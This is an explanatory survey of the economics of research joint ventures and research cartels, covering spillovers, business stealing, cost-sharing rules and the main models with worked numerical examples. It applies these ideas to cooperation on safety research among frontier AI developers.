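# Research joint ventures and cooperative research among rivals, applied to AI safety

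## Joint research between rivals and its two possible effects

A research joint venture is an agreement in which firms share research results, or run research together, but still sell separately. A venture with many members, often with a common laboratory or public money, is called a research consortium. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives three examples: Japan's Very Large-Scale Integration programme, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States, and Europe's ESPRIT programme for information technology. Members usually keep to precompetitive research, meaning research whose results they use as inputs rather than sell in competition with one another.

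Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals, but by the late 1980s American and European rules made allowances for joint research. The rationale is that firms acting alone may do the wrong amount of research, and cooperation might correct that. Cooperation could also make the problem worse, because rivalry is one of the reasons firms do research. Economists have modelled these effects since the 1980s. The same question now arises for safety research at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

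### Why a firm's return differs from society's

A firm decides whether to fund a research project by comparing the cost with the extra profit it expects, called the private return. The social return also includes the effects on everyone else, chiefly rivals and customers. Spillovers, business stealing and duplication all create a gap between the two returns, but some make the private return higher than the social return and others make it lower.

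A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches rivals without payment. Economists write it as β, which runs from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). Suppose firms A and B make the same component, and A pays for research that cuts its production cost by 6 per unit. If β is one half, B learns enough from A's publications, former staff and product to cut its own cost by 3 per unit. Spillovers make firms invest too little in research because each firm ignores its rivals' savings when it decides what to fund. A will therefore turn down some projects that would have been worth their cost to the two firms and their customers together.

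Business stealing is the profit a rival loses when a firm's research makes that firm a stronger competitor. Suppose B earns 60 from a group of customers, and A can win them all by spending 50 on a new feature that the customers value at only 5 in total. A gains 10, so it goes ahead with the project. B loses 60 and the customers gain 5, so together the three are 45 worse off. Here the private return is larger than the social return, and A invests too much.

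In the simpler case of duplication, A and B each spend 50 to solve the same problem and reach the same answer, so the industry spends 100 on a finding that costs 50. Each firm was right to spend the money, given that neither could use the other's work. How much of the spending is wasted depends on how uncertain the research is. If two independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, the second raises the chance of at least one success to 75%. Repeating work that a rival has already shown to succeed adds much less.

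Theory alone cannot settle which of these effects is larger. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured them in data on US firms. Because firms in a promising field all tend to spend more on research and do better at the same time, whether or not they learn from one another, the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, which affect a firm's spending for reasons unrelated to how promising its field is. They found that spillovers clearly outweighed business stealing and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

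So the typical US firm probably does too little research from society's point of view. But that is an average over many industries and kinds of research, and business stealing could easily be the larger force in some markets.

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, considered joint research alongside two other standard remedies for underinvestment in research, strong patents and subsidies. Strong patents restore the incentive to invest by keeping other firms from using the results, but they also stop useful knowledge from spreading. Subsidies let knowledge spread, but firms may relabel ordinary spending as research to collect them. Cooperation gives the firms that benefit from a project a part in deciding whether to pay for it, and it can remove duplication.

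### Research first, then the market

Most of the models have two stages. Firms choose how much research to do, and then, with their costs settled, they compete for customers. Research comes first because a firm can change its output or price much faster than it can redo its research. Economists solve these models backwards. They work out the market outcome for every possible pair of research levels, and then work out which levels the firms would choose, knowing those outcomes.

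A firm goes from the research stage into the market with its effective research, which is its own research plus what it receives from others. If A does x_A of research and B does x_B, A's effective research is x_A + βx_B. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each unit of effective research lowers the cost of production by one unit.

The usual assumption for the market stage is Cournot competition, named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Suppose the price equals 100 minus the total number of units that A and B sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. If B sells 20 units, A does best by selling 20 as well. The price is then 60, and A earns 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400 in total. Selling 19 or 21 would earn A only 399. The same is true for B, so neither firm gains by changing its quantity, and the market settles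 at 20 units each.

Now suppose A's research cuts A's unit cost from 40 to 34. The table shows the results at three levels of spillover after both firms have adjusted their quantities, excluding the cost of the research. The gain to buyers is the increase in the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

| Spillover β | B's unit cost | Change in A's profit | Change in B's profit | Gain to buyers | Total |
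|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | +176 | −76 | +82 | +182 |
| 0.5 | 37 | +129 | 0 | +124.5 | +253.5 |
| 1 | 34 | +84 | +84 | +168 | +336 |

With no spillover, B loses 76 to business stealing. With a full spillover, B gains 84 because its costs fall as far as A's. Halfway between, B's lower costs exactly offset the stronger competition from A. The underinvestment problem arises because A's reward falls by more than half as β rises from 0 to 1, while the total nearly doubles.

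Business stealing does little damage in the top row because B's loss and the buyers' gain almost cancel, so A's private return of 176 is close to the social return of 182. Serious overinvestment occurs only in cases like the unwanted feature, where a firm takes customers without benefiting them much.

### Three things that "cooperation" can mean

People use the word for at least three arrangements, and they have different effects.

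Firms can form a research cartel, in which they set their research budgets jointly to maximise combined profit, without necessarily sharing results. They can also share results while each decides alone how much to spend, which in the models amounts to raising β. Or they can run one laboratory, with a common budget and results open to all members.

The same two firms show how much these differ. Suppose either firm can spend 120 on the project that cuts unit cost from 40 to 34, and neither learns the other's results unless they agree to share them.

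| Arrangement | Projects run | Research spending | Change in the firms' combined profit | Gain to buyers | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm acts alone | 2 | 240 | −72 | +168 | +96 |
| Budgets set together, results kept private | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Results shared, budgets separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One laboratory | 1 | 120 | +48 | +168 | +216 |

When the firms act alone, both run the project and both end up poorer than if neither had. Each would still lose by stopping, because its rival would then have lower costs while its own stayed the same. The benefit goes to buyers. In a research cartel, the firms cancel both projects because their combined result is a loss. If the firms share results but not costs, the project also doesn't go ahead, because a firm that pays 120 gets back only 84, and each would rather wait for the other to do it. With a single laboratory,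 the firms split the cost, so each pays 60 for a gain of 84, and the project is run once instead of twice.

These figures depend on the cost of the project. If it cost 80, one firm would run it even with results shared, since 84 would cover the cost, and a research cartel would run one project instead of none. But in general, sharing costs and sharing results are separate choices with separate effects. In Katz's model, which is built around this distinction, firms decide whether to join, then agree on rules for splitting costs and sharing output, and only then do research and compete. Katz finds that royalty-free cross-licensing, in which each firm may use the others' discoveries for free, makes research more efficient but lowers the amount of innovation, as in the third row of the table.

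None of the three arrangements involves selling together. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin treated joint selling as a separate type of agreement, in which partners extend their cooperation from research to the resulting products. The usual defence of such agreements is that the partners need joint control of the products to earn back what they spent. The danger is collusion, in which rivals openly or tacitly coordinate prices, output, quality or the pace of innovation.

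### The two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that pooling research raises total effort, because a firm in a joint agreement has reason to count the benefit its research brings to others, which it would ignore on its own. The opposing hypothesis is that pooling lowers total effort, because firms do much of their research to get ahead of rivals, and firms that decide together have no reason to fund research to get ahead of each other.

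Either effect can occur with the same firms and the same project. In the example with no leakage, setting budgets together cut the number of projects from two to none. If everything leaks with or without an agreement, neither firm acting alone will pay 120 for a private gain of 84, so neither runs the project. Firms that set their budgets together compare 120 with a combined gain of 168, and they run it. Only β differs between the two cases, and in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model too, the size of the spillover determines whether cooperation raises or lowers research.

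Katz's analysis adds that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, when knowledge would leak without them, when extensive sharing is technically possible, and when the agreement covers basic research instead of product development. Competition matters because it determines how much of a shared improvement the firms can keep. Members that sell in unrelated markets don't compete for customers, so sharing doesn't reduce their sales. At the other extreme, if A and B sold identical goods and competed on price instead of quantity, the benefit of a cost cut they shared would go entirely to their customers, and neither firm would have a reason to pay for it.

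Katz also considered the fear that rivals might use a joint venture to hold back innovation, and thought it would not be much of a problem as long as each member could still do its own research. The example supports this when nothing leaks. If a research cartel cancels the project, each firm can still make a private gain of 176 by spending 120 on its own research, so the agreement survives only if it can stop members from doing that.

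The hypotheses are hard to test on real ventures, partly because "effort" can mean either research spending or effective research. In the example, the single laboratory halves research spending, from 240 to 120, yet each firm gets the same cost reduction it would have had without the joint laboratory. A drop in members' budgets after a venture forms could therefore reflect either savings on duplicated work or weaker rivalry, and budget figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

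### Safety research at AI companies

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed what AI safety research should cover at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), limits the term to technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and excludes policy research. It covers methods for assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as their designers specify, and monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. In practice, the boundary between safety and performance is blurry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers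 and improves both. Such work can win customers, so business stealing may be present in safety research too. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Supporters of cooperation expect something close to the first hypothesis. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that exchanging methods would avoid redundant work and raise the minimum level of safety across the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspects the leading developers of wanting to write the rules for everyone else. He called their proposals "a cartel by another name" in an essay quoted by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

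## Setting research budgets together: the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model

The 1988 model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin compares two firms setting their research budgets separately with the same two firms setting them jointly in a research cartel. The spillover β is the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of deciding together from any gain from better sharing.

### The market stage

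The firms sell identical goods. If they sell Q units in total, the price is a − bQ, where a is the price at which sales stop and b is how much each further unit lowers the price. Firm i has a unit cost of A before any research. Its effective research lowers that to A − x_i − βx_j, where x_j is the rival's research. Research costs the firm γx_i²/2, so each unit of research costs more than the one before it. With γ = 4, one unit costs 2 and two units cost 8.

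Working backwards, suppose the firms have finished their research and have unit costs c_i and c_j. Firm i earns (a − bQ − c_i)q_i in the market from an output of q_i. It gains by selling more until the revenue from one more unit, a − 2bq_i − bq_j, has fallen to c_i. The same is true of firm j, and solving the two conditions together gives

q_i = (a − 2c_i + c_j) / 3b

So a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. Substituting the costs after research gives

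q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The model's main result comes from the term (2β − 1)x_j. When firm j does one more unit of research, its own cost falls by 1, and firm i loses 1/(3b) units of output to a stronger rival. But firm i's cost also falls, by β, which adds 2β/(3b) units. The two effects cancel when β is one half. Firm j's research reduces firm i's output when β is lower, because business stealing outweighs the spillover, and increases it when β is higher. Firm i's profit moves in the same direction as its output, since a firm's market profit in this model is bq_i².

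### The research stage

A firm acting alone adds research until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit of x_i raises the firm's market profit by 2(2 − β)q_i/3 and its research bill by γx_i. Setting these equal, with both firms doing the same amount, gives

x_alone = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that set budgets together also count the effect on the other firm's profit, which is 2(2β − 1)q_j/3. With equal outputs, the combined gain from one more unit is 2(1 + β)q/3, and

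x_joint = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The only difference is that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, so x_joint is larger exactly when β is above one half. The firms do more research above one half because each firm's research then benefits the other, and they cut back below one half because it then harms the other.

The threshold does not depend on the number of firms. Leahy and Neary (2005), in *Symmetric research joint ventures*, solve the model for n firms that all join the agreement, with the same β between every pair. Each additional rival also receives the leaked results and becomes a stronger competitor, but this is offset because a firm's output responds more to its own cost when it has more rivals. Its own cost has a weight of n, and each rival's cost has a weight of 1. A unit of research by firm j therefore changes firm i's output in proportion to nβ − 1 − (n − 2)β, which equals 2β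 − 1 for any n.

Both formulas assume that the firms do equal amounts of research, but sometimes they would not. For firms that set their budgets separately, Buccella, Fanti and Gori, in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, explain a condition that Irene Henriques added in 1990: a firm must respond to a change in its rival's research with a smaller change of its own. If it responds with a larger one, a small increase by one firm leads the other to cut by more, which leads the first to expand again, and the gap between their budgets grows. With no spillover, this happens when bγ is below 4/3, meaning that research is very cheap for what it achieves.

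Shaffer and Salant (1998) pointed out in *Optimal asymmetric strategies in research joint ventures* that identical firms in a research cartel can sometimes earn more together by setting unequal budgets, even though equal budgets minimize the total cost of research. Suppose the firms start with equal research and shift an amount d from one to the other. Their combined market profit rises by 2(1 − β)²d²/b, because the lower-cost firm now makes more of the output, and their combined research costs rise by γd². The shift raises their joint profit if bγ is less than 2(1 − β)². A cartel with unequal budgets may do more research in total than the formula for x_joint implies.

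Leahy and Neary accept this but show that it rarely affects the comparison with separate budgets. It never does when the spillover is above one half. With no spillover and two firms, it matters only if bγ is between 4/3 and 2. The separate-budget solution becomes stable at 4/3. The range narrows as the number of firms grows.

### A worked example

Take a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4, so that bγ is 4 and equal research is the right solution in both cases. The table gives results for a low and a high spillover. Under full monopoly, the firms set both output and research together. The social optimum is the research and output that maximise welfare, which is the buyers' gain plus the firms' profits after paying for research.

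| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Welfare, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 | Welfare, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 1.14 | 7.58 | 52.2 | 0.76 | 7.58 | 55.1 |
| Joint budgets | 0.72 | 7.25 | 50.4 | 1.22 | 8.13 | 60.1 |
| Full monopoly | 0.82 | 5.49 | 42.6 | 1.41 | 6.27 | 51.0 |
| Social optimum | 1.83 | 12.20 | 61.0 | 3.78 | 16.81 | 84.0 |

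Setting budgets jointly cuts each firm's research by 36% at the low spillover and raises it by 61% at the high spillover. Output and welfare move in the same direction as research in both cases.

Firms acting alone do a third less research when β is 0.8 than when it is 0.2, yet they produce the same output because more of each firm's work reaches the other. Effective research is 1.36 per firm in both columns; the figures match exactly because the two values of β are equally far from one half. The problem is that a unit of research is much more valuable to the industry at the higher spillover, and firms acting alone respond by doing less of it.

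A full monopoly does more research than a research cartel at both spillover levels, because it keeps savings that competition would pass on to buyers. But it also restricts output, so welfare is lowest under monopoly at both levels. Ranking these arrangements by research alone would therefore put monopoly above the research cartel, even though monopoly is worse for society.

Because of a reversed inequality, the original article wrongly ranked full monopoly above separate budgets in the amount of research done at low spillovers. An erratum by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, corrects this. A monopoly does more research than separate firms only if β is above about 0.41. At lower values, separate firms come closest to the optimum, as with 1.14 against 0.82 in the table. Between 0.41 and 0.5, a monopoly does more research than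 separate firms and a research cartel does less.

Even where joint budgets help, the gain is small. At β = 0.8, they close about 17% of the welfare gap between separate budgets and the optimum. Much of the remaining gap comes from the market stage, because the optimum requires price to equal unit cost, which no research agreement can achieve. Leahy and Neary found a similar pattern in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, using simulations with somewhat more effective research. When spillovers were high, joint budgets left welfare only slightly above the level of a full cartel.

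With two firms, the optimum always involves more research than the firms would do under any of the three arrangements, but this need not hold in larger industries. Suzumura (1990), in *Cooperative and Non-cooperative R&D in Oligopoly with Spillovers*, found that several firms acting alone may do more research than is socially best if nothing leaks. In the example, this happens with just three firms. At β = 0 each does 1.03 units, compared with 0.91 if a planner chose one level for all three. Joint budgets would reduce this to 0.32, far below the planner's level.

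### Which firms want the agreement

Identical firms never lose by setting budgets together, because they could always agree on the amounts they would have chosen separately. At β = 0.2 each firm's profit rises from 11.77 to 12.08, while buyers lose 2.44 in total. Rivals' eagerness to form a research cartel is therefore not evidence that the cartel will increase research.

The benefit of setting research budgets together is easiest to see when no research leaks to the rival. Buccella and colleagues describe the decision to invest in that case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms invest and both earn less than if neither had. In the example, each firm earns 10.94 with research and would earn 11.11 if research were impossible. They also find that the dilemma can disappear when the firms' products differ enough, because a cost advantage then takes fewer customers from the rival.

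Unequal firms may disagree about whether to cooperate. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, simulated pairs in which one firm had research costs, production costs or both up to five times as high as the other's. A firm with much cheaper research, but little or no advantage in production, generally preferred to set its own budget, while its weaker rival wanted the agreement. When much of a firm's research leaks to its rival, a joint budget requires the better researcher to do much more work at its own expense, and the rival shares the benefit. When little leaks, the better researcher has to give up research that would have won it sales.

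If the advantage was in production instead, the preferences switched, and the stronger firm wanted to cooperate. The two firms' total research still followed the 1988 pattern in all of these cases. So differences between firms seem to affect whether a research cartel forms more than what it would do, at least when members don't pay each other.

Unequal spillovers can have a similar effect. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that a firm with a low spillover rate would rather compete with a high-spillover rival than join an agreement that pools results as well as budgets. The firm already learns a good deal from its rival and gives away little.

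### Firms that compete on price

The one-half threshold also depends on the assumptions that firms compete on quantity and sell identical products. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D cooperatives*, relaxed both. He used θ to measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With quantity competition among any number of firms, joint budgets raise research when β is above θ/2. This threshold is one half for identical products and falls as products become less alike. With two firms that compete on price, the threshold is θ/(2 − θ²), which is always higher.

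| Similarity of products θ | Threshold with quantity competition | Threshold with price competition, two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0.50 | Close to 1 |

When firms compete on price and their products are nearly identical, setting research budgets jointly lowers research unless almost all of it leaks to rivals. Under price competition, the leakage needed for joint budgets to raise research also increases with the number of firms. At θ = 0.8, it rises from 0.59 with two firms to 0.64 with five.

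Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008), in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D*, explain why price competition has this effect. They use a version of the model in which knowledge leaks during research instead of from the finished results. If firm i's research leaks and lowers firm j's cost, firm j cuts its price, which forces firm i to cut its own, and both earn less. Firms that set budgets together take this into account and limit their research spending. Quantity competition doesn't set off these price cuts, so a leak more clearly raises combined profit.

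The type of competition therefore matters about as much as the spillover. A spillover of 0.5 is enough for joint budgets to raise research among price-setting firms whose products are moderately different, but not among those whose products are close substitutes.

### Timing and uncertainty

In the 1988 model, each firm sees its rival's research before choosing output. Research therefore does more than cut costs, since a firm with visibly lower costs can push its rival into producing less. Leahy and Neary's study of public policy also covers firms that choose research and output at the same time, and so can't use research this way. Setting budgets jointly then raises research at any positive spillover. With the worked example's numbers and β = 0.2, it raises research from 0.93 to 1.14 per firm, whereas in the original model it lowered research. The spillover threshold of one half exists only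 because firms do some of their research to influence their rivals' later decisions. If rivals can't observe research, or can't react to it, there is less reason to fear a research cartel.

The firms also make each decision only once. Cellini and Lambertini (2009), in *Dynamic R&D with spillovers*, let them invest over a long period and concluded that, once investment settles, the firms' interest in cooperating matches society's at every level of spillover. That would remove the conflict seen at β = 0.2, where the firms gained and buyers lost more. But a later comment on the article found a flaw in the solution for separate budgets. The solution assumes that firms follow investment plans fixed at the start, even though they would want to depart from those plans as their costs changed. The result is therefore not a strong reason to set aside the one-period conclusion.

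Research in the model is also certain to succeed. Randomness alone does not seem to change much, since later models with uncertain results also found that cooperation raises research when spillovers are large. Hinloopen notes, however, that if only the first firm to succeed will earn a profit, rivals may jointly decide not to race at all.

Some laboratory experiments have tested whether people make the choices that these models predict. Halbheer reports that participants invested more than the joint-profit-maximising amount when there was no spillover, and less when there was one. The first result fits the idea that, without spillovers, separate firms do more research than is best for them jointly. In *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, Suetens found that pairs voluntarily reached the joint-profit level only when spillovers were complete and they could talk to each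 other. In the other cases, their choices moved towards the separate-budget level. Laboratory participants have far less at stake than firms, but the result suggests that talking is not enough to sustain a research cartel at lower spillovers, and that members would need a way to enforce the agreed budgets.

### What determines the spillover

Much depends on β, and in their erratum d'Aspremont and Jacquemin discuss what makes it high or low. They expect general, precompetitive research to leak more than applied development, because a firm finds it harder to keep the benefits to itself. That supports Katz's preference for agreements on basic research. They also expect more leakage where products are standardised, because a firm can more easily build a rival's results into a similar product. The effect on cooperation is less clear in this case, because Hinloopen's thresholds are also highest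 for similar products.

The agreement can also change β. Members are likely to learn more from one another than outsiders learn from them, and in a fully integrated laboratory β could reach 1.

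## Sharing results: the Kamien–Muller–Zang model

The 1988 model varies who sets research budgets but holds the amount of leakage fixed. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang model firms that can also agree to share their results. Hinloopen credits them with clearing up a confusion, since economists had used the same labels for agreements to set budgets together and agreements to exchange results. Treating these as separate choices gives four arrangements, shown here with the 1992 names in brackets.

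| | Results leak at the natural rate | Members share all results |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | Independent research | Sharing with separate budgets ("RJV competition") |
| Joint budgets | Research cartel ("R&D cartel") | Sharing with joint budgets ("RJV cartel") |

The natural rate is the spillover that occurs without any agreement. Full sharing raises the spillover rate, β, to 1, so a firm's effective research changes from x_i + βx_j to x_i + x_j, which is the same for both firms. They enter the market with equal costs however much each spent on research, so neither can use research to get ahead of the other.

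The earlier example, with a − A = 10, b = 1, γ = 4 and a natural spillover of 0.2, shows how the four compare. The figures come from the 1988 formulas, with β = 1 in the last two rows.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Cut in unit cost | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 1.14 | 1.36 | 11.8 | 28.7 | 52.2 |
| Research cartel | 0.72 | 0.87 | 12.1 | 26.3 | 50.4 |
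| Sharing, separate budgets | 0.63 | 1.25 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 54.7 |
| Sharing, joint budgets | 1.43 | 2.86 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 65.3 |

Firms that share all their results but set their research budgets separately each do 45% less research than independent firms. Their unit cost still falls by almost as much, 1.25 compared with 1.36, because each firm gets all of the other's research instead of a fifth of it. The smaller fall in cost leaves the price slightly higher and buyers slightly worse off. Firms that share results and also set their budgets jointly cut unit cost by 2.86, about twice as much as independent firms, and they and their customers do best.

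### Why sharing alone reduces research

By the earlier formula, a firm acting alone at the natural spillover of 0.2 gains 1.2q in market profit from one more unit of research, where q is its output. With full sharing it gains only 0.67q, because its rival's cost falls by just as much and the rival competes harder. The research costs the same in both cases, so the firm does less of it under full sharing.

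The other firm also gains 0.67q from that unit of research, but the first firm ignores this gain. With a joint budget, the firms count both gains, a total of 1.33q, which is more than an independent firm would have counted. Joint budgeting had the opposite effect in the research cartel, where business stealing outweighed the leaks. An agreement to share results therefore changes whether joint budgeting increases or reduces research.

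Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, likewise summarise the 1992 result as showing that prices are lower and profits higher when all the firms in an industry share information fully and coordinate their investments than when they do only one or neither. Yang, in *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D*, applied the four arrangements to research that improves quality instead of cutting costs, and again found that spending was highest when firms shared information and budgeted jointly.

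### Leaks in results and leaks in spending

The table above follows d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, who assumed that the results of research spill over. If a rival cuts its unit cost by 1 and β is 0.2, the firm's own cost falls by 0.2. Kamien, Muller and Zang assumed instead that research spending spills over. If the rival spends 1, the firm benefits as if it had spent another 0.2 in its own laboratory, with the usual diminishing returns. This difference has a large effect on how good joint research looks.

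In the example, a laboratory that spends 2 cuts unit cost by 1, and it would have to spend 8 to cut it by 2. Suppose two firms spend 2 each and share everything. If their results add up, both firms' unit costs fall by 2, for a total outlay of 4. The same 4 would cut unit cost by only 1.41 if one laboratory spent it, and by 2.83 if four laboratories split it equally and shared their results. If spending adds up instead, the 4 cuts unit cost by 1.41 whether it is spent by one laboratory or by two that share fully.

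Amir (1998), in *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, compared the two models and judged the 1988 version invalid for large spillovers. The 2000 article of the same title uses the milder phrase "of questionable validity". Amir, Jin and Troege, in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, later proposed testing whether a given sum always achieves more in one laboratory than when split between two independent ones with natural spillovers between them. Models in which spending leaks broadly pass this test, but models in which results leak generally fail it when research has diminishing returns. With the research costs in the example, the latter fail once β is above about 0.41, so the full-sharing rows of the table are well inside the doubtful range.

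Here are the four arrangements again under both assumptions. The cost of research inside a single laboratory is the same throughout.

| Arrangement | Cut in unit cost, results leak | Cut in unit cost, spending leaks | Welfare, results leak | Welfare, spending leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 1.36 | 1.11 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Research cartel | 0.87 | 0.71 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Sharing, separate budgets | 1.25 | 0.59 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
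| Sharing, joint budgets | 2.86 | 1.25 | 65.3 | 53.1 |

Sharing with joint budgets is still the best arrangement, but its advantage over independent research shrinks from 110% to about 13%. Sharing with separate budgets falls from second place to last. When results leak, sharing with separate budgets raises welfare despite the slightly higher price, because the firms save so much on research. When spending leaks, each firm saves money by cutting its research budget by 83%, but earns less in the market because its unit costs are higher. The firms' combined profit therefore rises by only 0.9, while buyers lose 2.5.

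Having more firms makes this worse. With five firms and leaks in spending, independent research cuts unit cost by 0.62, while sharing with separate budgets cuts it by only 0.14, because each firm pays for its own research but shares every improvement with four rivals. Sharing with joint budgets cuts unit cost by 0.75.

Another result weakens the case that joint ventures benefit buyers. If spending leaks and the natural spillover is zero, firms that share results and budget jointly achieve the same cost reduction as independent firms. The firms still gain because they spend less, but in this version of the model buyers gain only to the extent that leakage had been discouraging research.

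*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) describes a classroom game that illustrates this. Each student seller starts with a unit cost of 25 and can lower it by the square root of the amount invested. One seller's investment doesn't lower the other's cost unless they agree to share results. In theory, independent sellers invest 18.4 each, which lowers their unit costs by 4.3. Sellers who share results and set investments jointly get the same reduction by investing 9.2 each, because the pooled 18.4 lowers both sellers' costs. Predicted investment is much lower under the other two arrangements, at 3.5 for a research cartel and 1.8 for sharing with separate budgets.

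When Goeree and Hinloopen ran the game with economics students in Amsterdam, investment fell when sellers shared results but set their investments separately. Players who invested less over time were usually either responding to a rival's low investment or trying to free-ride on the rival's spending. In a session at a summer school attended mostly by Dutch competition and telecoms officials, investment rose sharply once the sellers could set it together. The amounts often differed from the predictions, though. Because the rules made agreed investments binding, the game is better evidence that people respond to these incentives than that they would keep to a joint budget in practice.

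Which assumption is right depends on what the laboratories are doing. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013) explain in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers* that adding up results assumes that rivals' research has no redundancies. That could be true if one firm is reducing wasted material and the other is speeding up assembly, since a factory can use both savings in full. It poorly describes two firms looking for the same improvement. Burr and colleagues report that Amir thought leaks in spending fit industries in general better.

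Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. A research cartel without sharing still lowers research when β is below one half and raises it when β is above one half. Burr and colleagues also found that firms gain most from forming a research cartel when the spillover is zero, which is also when the cartel reduces research the most. They suggest that competition authorities should be warier of these cartels in industries with low spillovers. *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004) uses a different cost curve, in which unit cost approaches zero but never reaches it. In that model, one laboratory with shared costs is best for both firms and society at every level of spillover.

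In the 1988 model, a monopoly does less research than separate firms when spillovers are low. But in *R&D with spillovers*, Stepanova and Tesoriere (2011) found that when the spillovers are in research spending, a monopoly always does more research than two firms, whether or not the two cooperate.

### One venture or several

In 1993, Kamien and Zang asked whether a single venture covering the whole industry is the best arrangement. The example suggests it may not be when there are four firms, with leaks in spending and a natural spillover of 0.2. Working independently, the firms cut unit cost by 0.73. A single venture with full sharing and a joint budget cuts it by 0.87. Two ventures of two firms each, with full sharing inside each venture and the natural spillover between them, cut it by 1.16.

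Unlike a single venture, each of the two ventures still has a rival, and this competition keeps up the pressure to invest. The members of each pair share results and costs, which removes some of the underinvestment. In this example, two ventures benefit buyers more than one does as long as the spillover between them is below one half. Above that, too much of the benefit from each venture's research goes to the other.

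Each firm earns 4.35 in the single venture and 3.86 in competing pairs, so the firms prefer the single venture. Their preference is again a poor guide to what is best for buyers.

### Sharing costs instead of setting budgets

Members can also correct the underinvestment without a joint budget. In Katz's 1986 model, they choose two rules before they do any research. The output-sharing rule sets how much of each result the others receive. The cost-sharing rule sets the fraction s of its own research bill that each member pays, with the others paying the rest. Each member then decides for itself how much research to do.

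The two rules have opposite effects on research. It can rise if members share costs but no more knowledge than would have leaked anyway, and it can fall if they share more knowledge but each pays for its own research. In the example with leaks in spending, splitting all research costs equally raises the cost reduction from 1.11 to 2.5, because each firm pays only half the cost of its own research. That is far more than the firms want, and they would earn less than they do independently. Full knowledge sharing without cost sharing lowers the cost reduction to 0.59.

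Used together, the rules can give the members whatever amount of research is most profitable for them as a group. For two firms that compete as in the example, the fraction that does this is

s = (2 − β) / (1 + β)

where β is now the amount of sharing they have agreed. With full sharing, s is one half. Each firm receives half of the combined benefit of its research and pays half of the cost, so its own best choice is also the best choice for the pair. With n members that share everything, the fraction is 1/n. A venture can therefore get the results of a joint budget while each member keeps control of its own research, provided that the members can check one another's bills and don't hold back what they learn.

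Katz also found that members of an industry-wide agreement always choose as much sharing as is technically possible. More sharing gives them the same effective research for less money, and they can use s, rather than limits on sharing, to adjust the amount of research.

But firms can use the same formula against buyers. If they can't share anything, s is 2. Each firm then pays for its own research and pays the other firm the same amount again. The firms are identical, so these payments cancel out, but each firm now faces double the price for research and does less of it. They end up spending as much on research as a cartel would, without having agreed on a budget. If they can't arrange such payments, they may settle for royalty-free cross-licensing, in which s is 1. Such licences lower innovation, which may be part of their appeal to firms that wanted to do less research. To predict how a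 joint venture will affect research, a competition authority should look at how its members divide the costs as well as what they share.

### Firms that choose which projects to run

In all of these models, firms decide how much research to do. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) also lets them choose which projects to run. Two firms face a range of possible approaches to a problem, some more expensive than others. Only one approach will work, and nobody knows in advance which. Each firm has a limited research budget and pays interest if it borrows more. The budget can also represent researchers' time or laboratory space, in which case borrowing represents using more expensive outside capacity.

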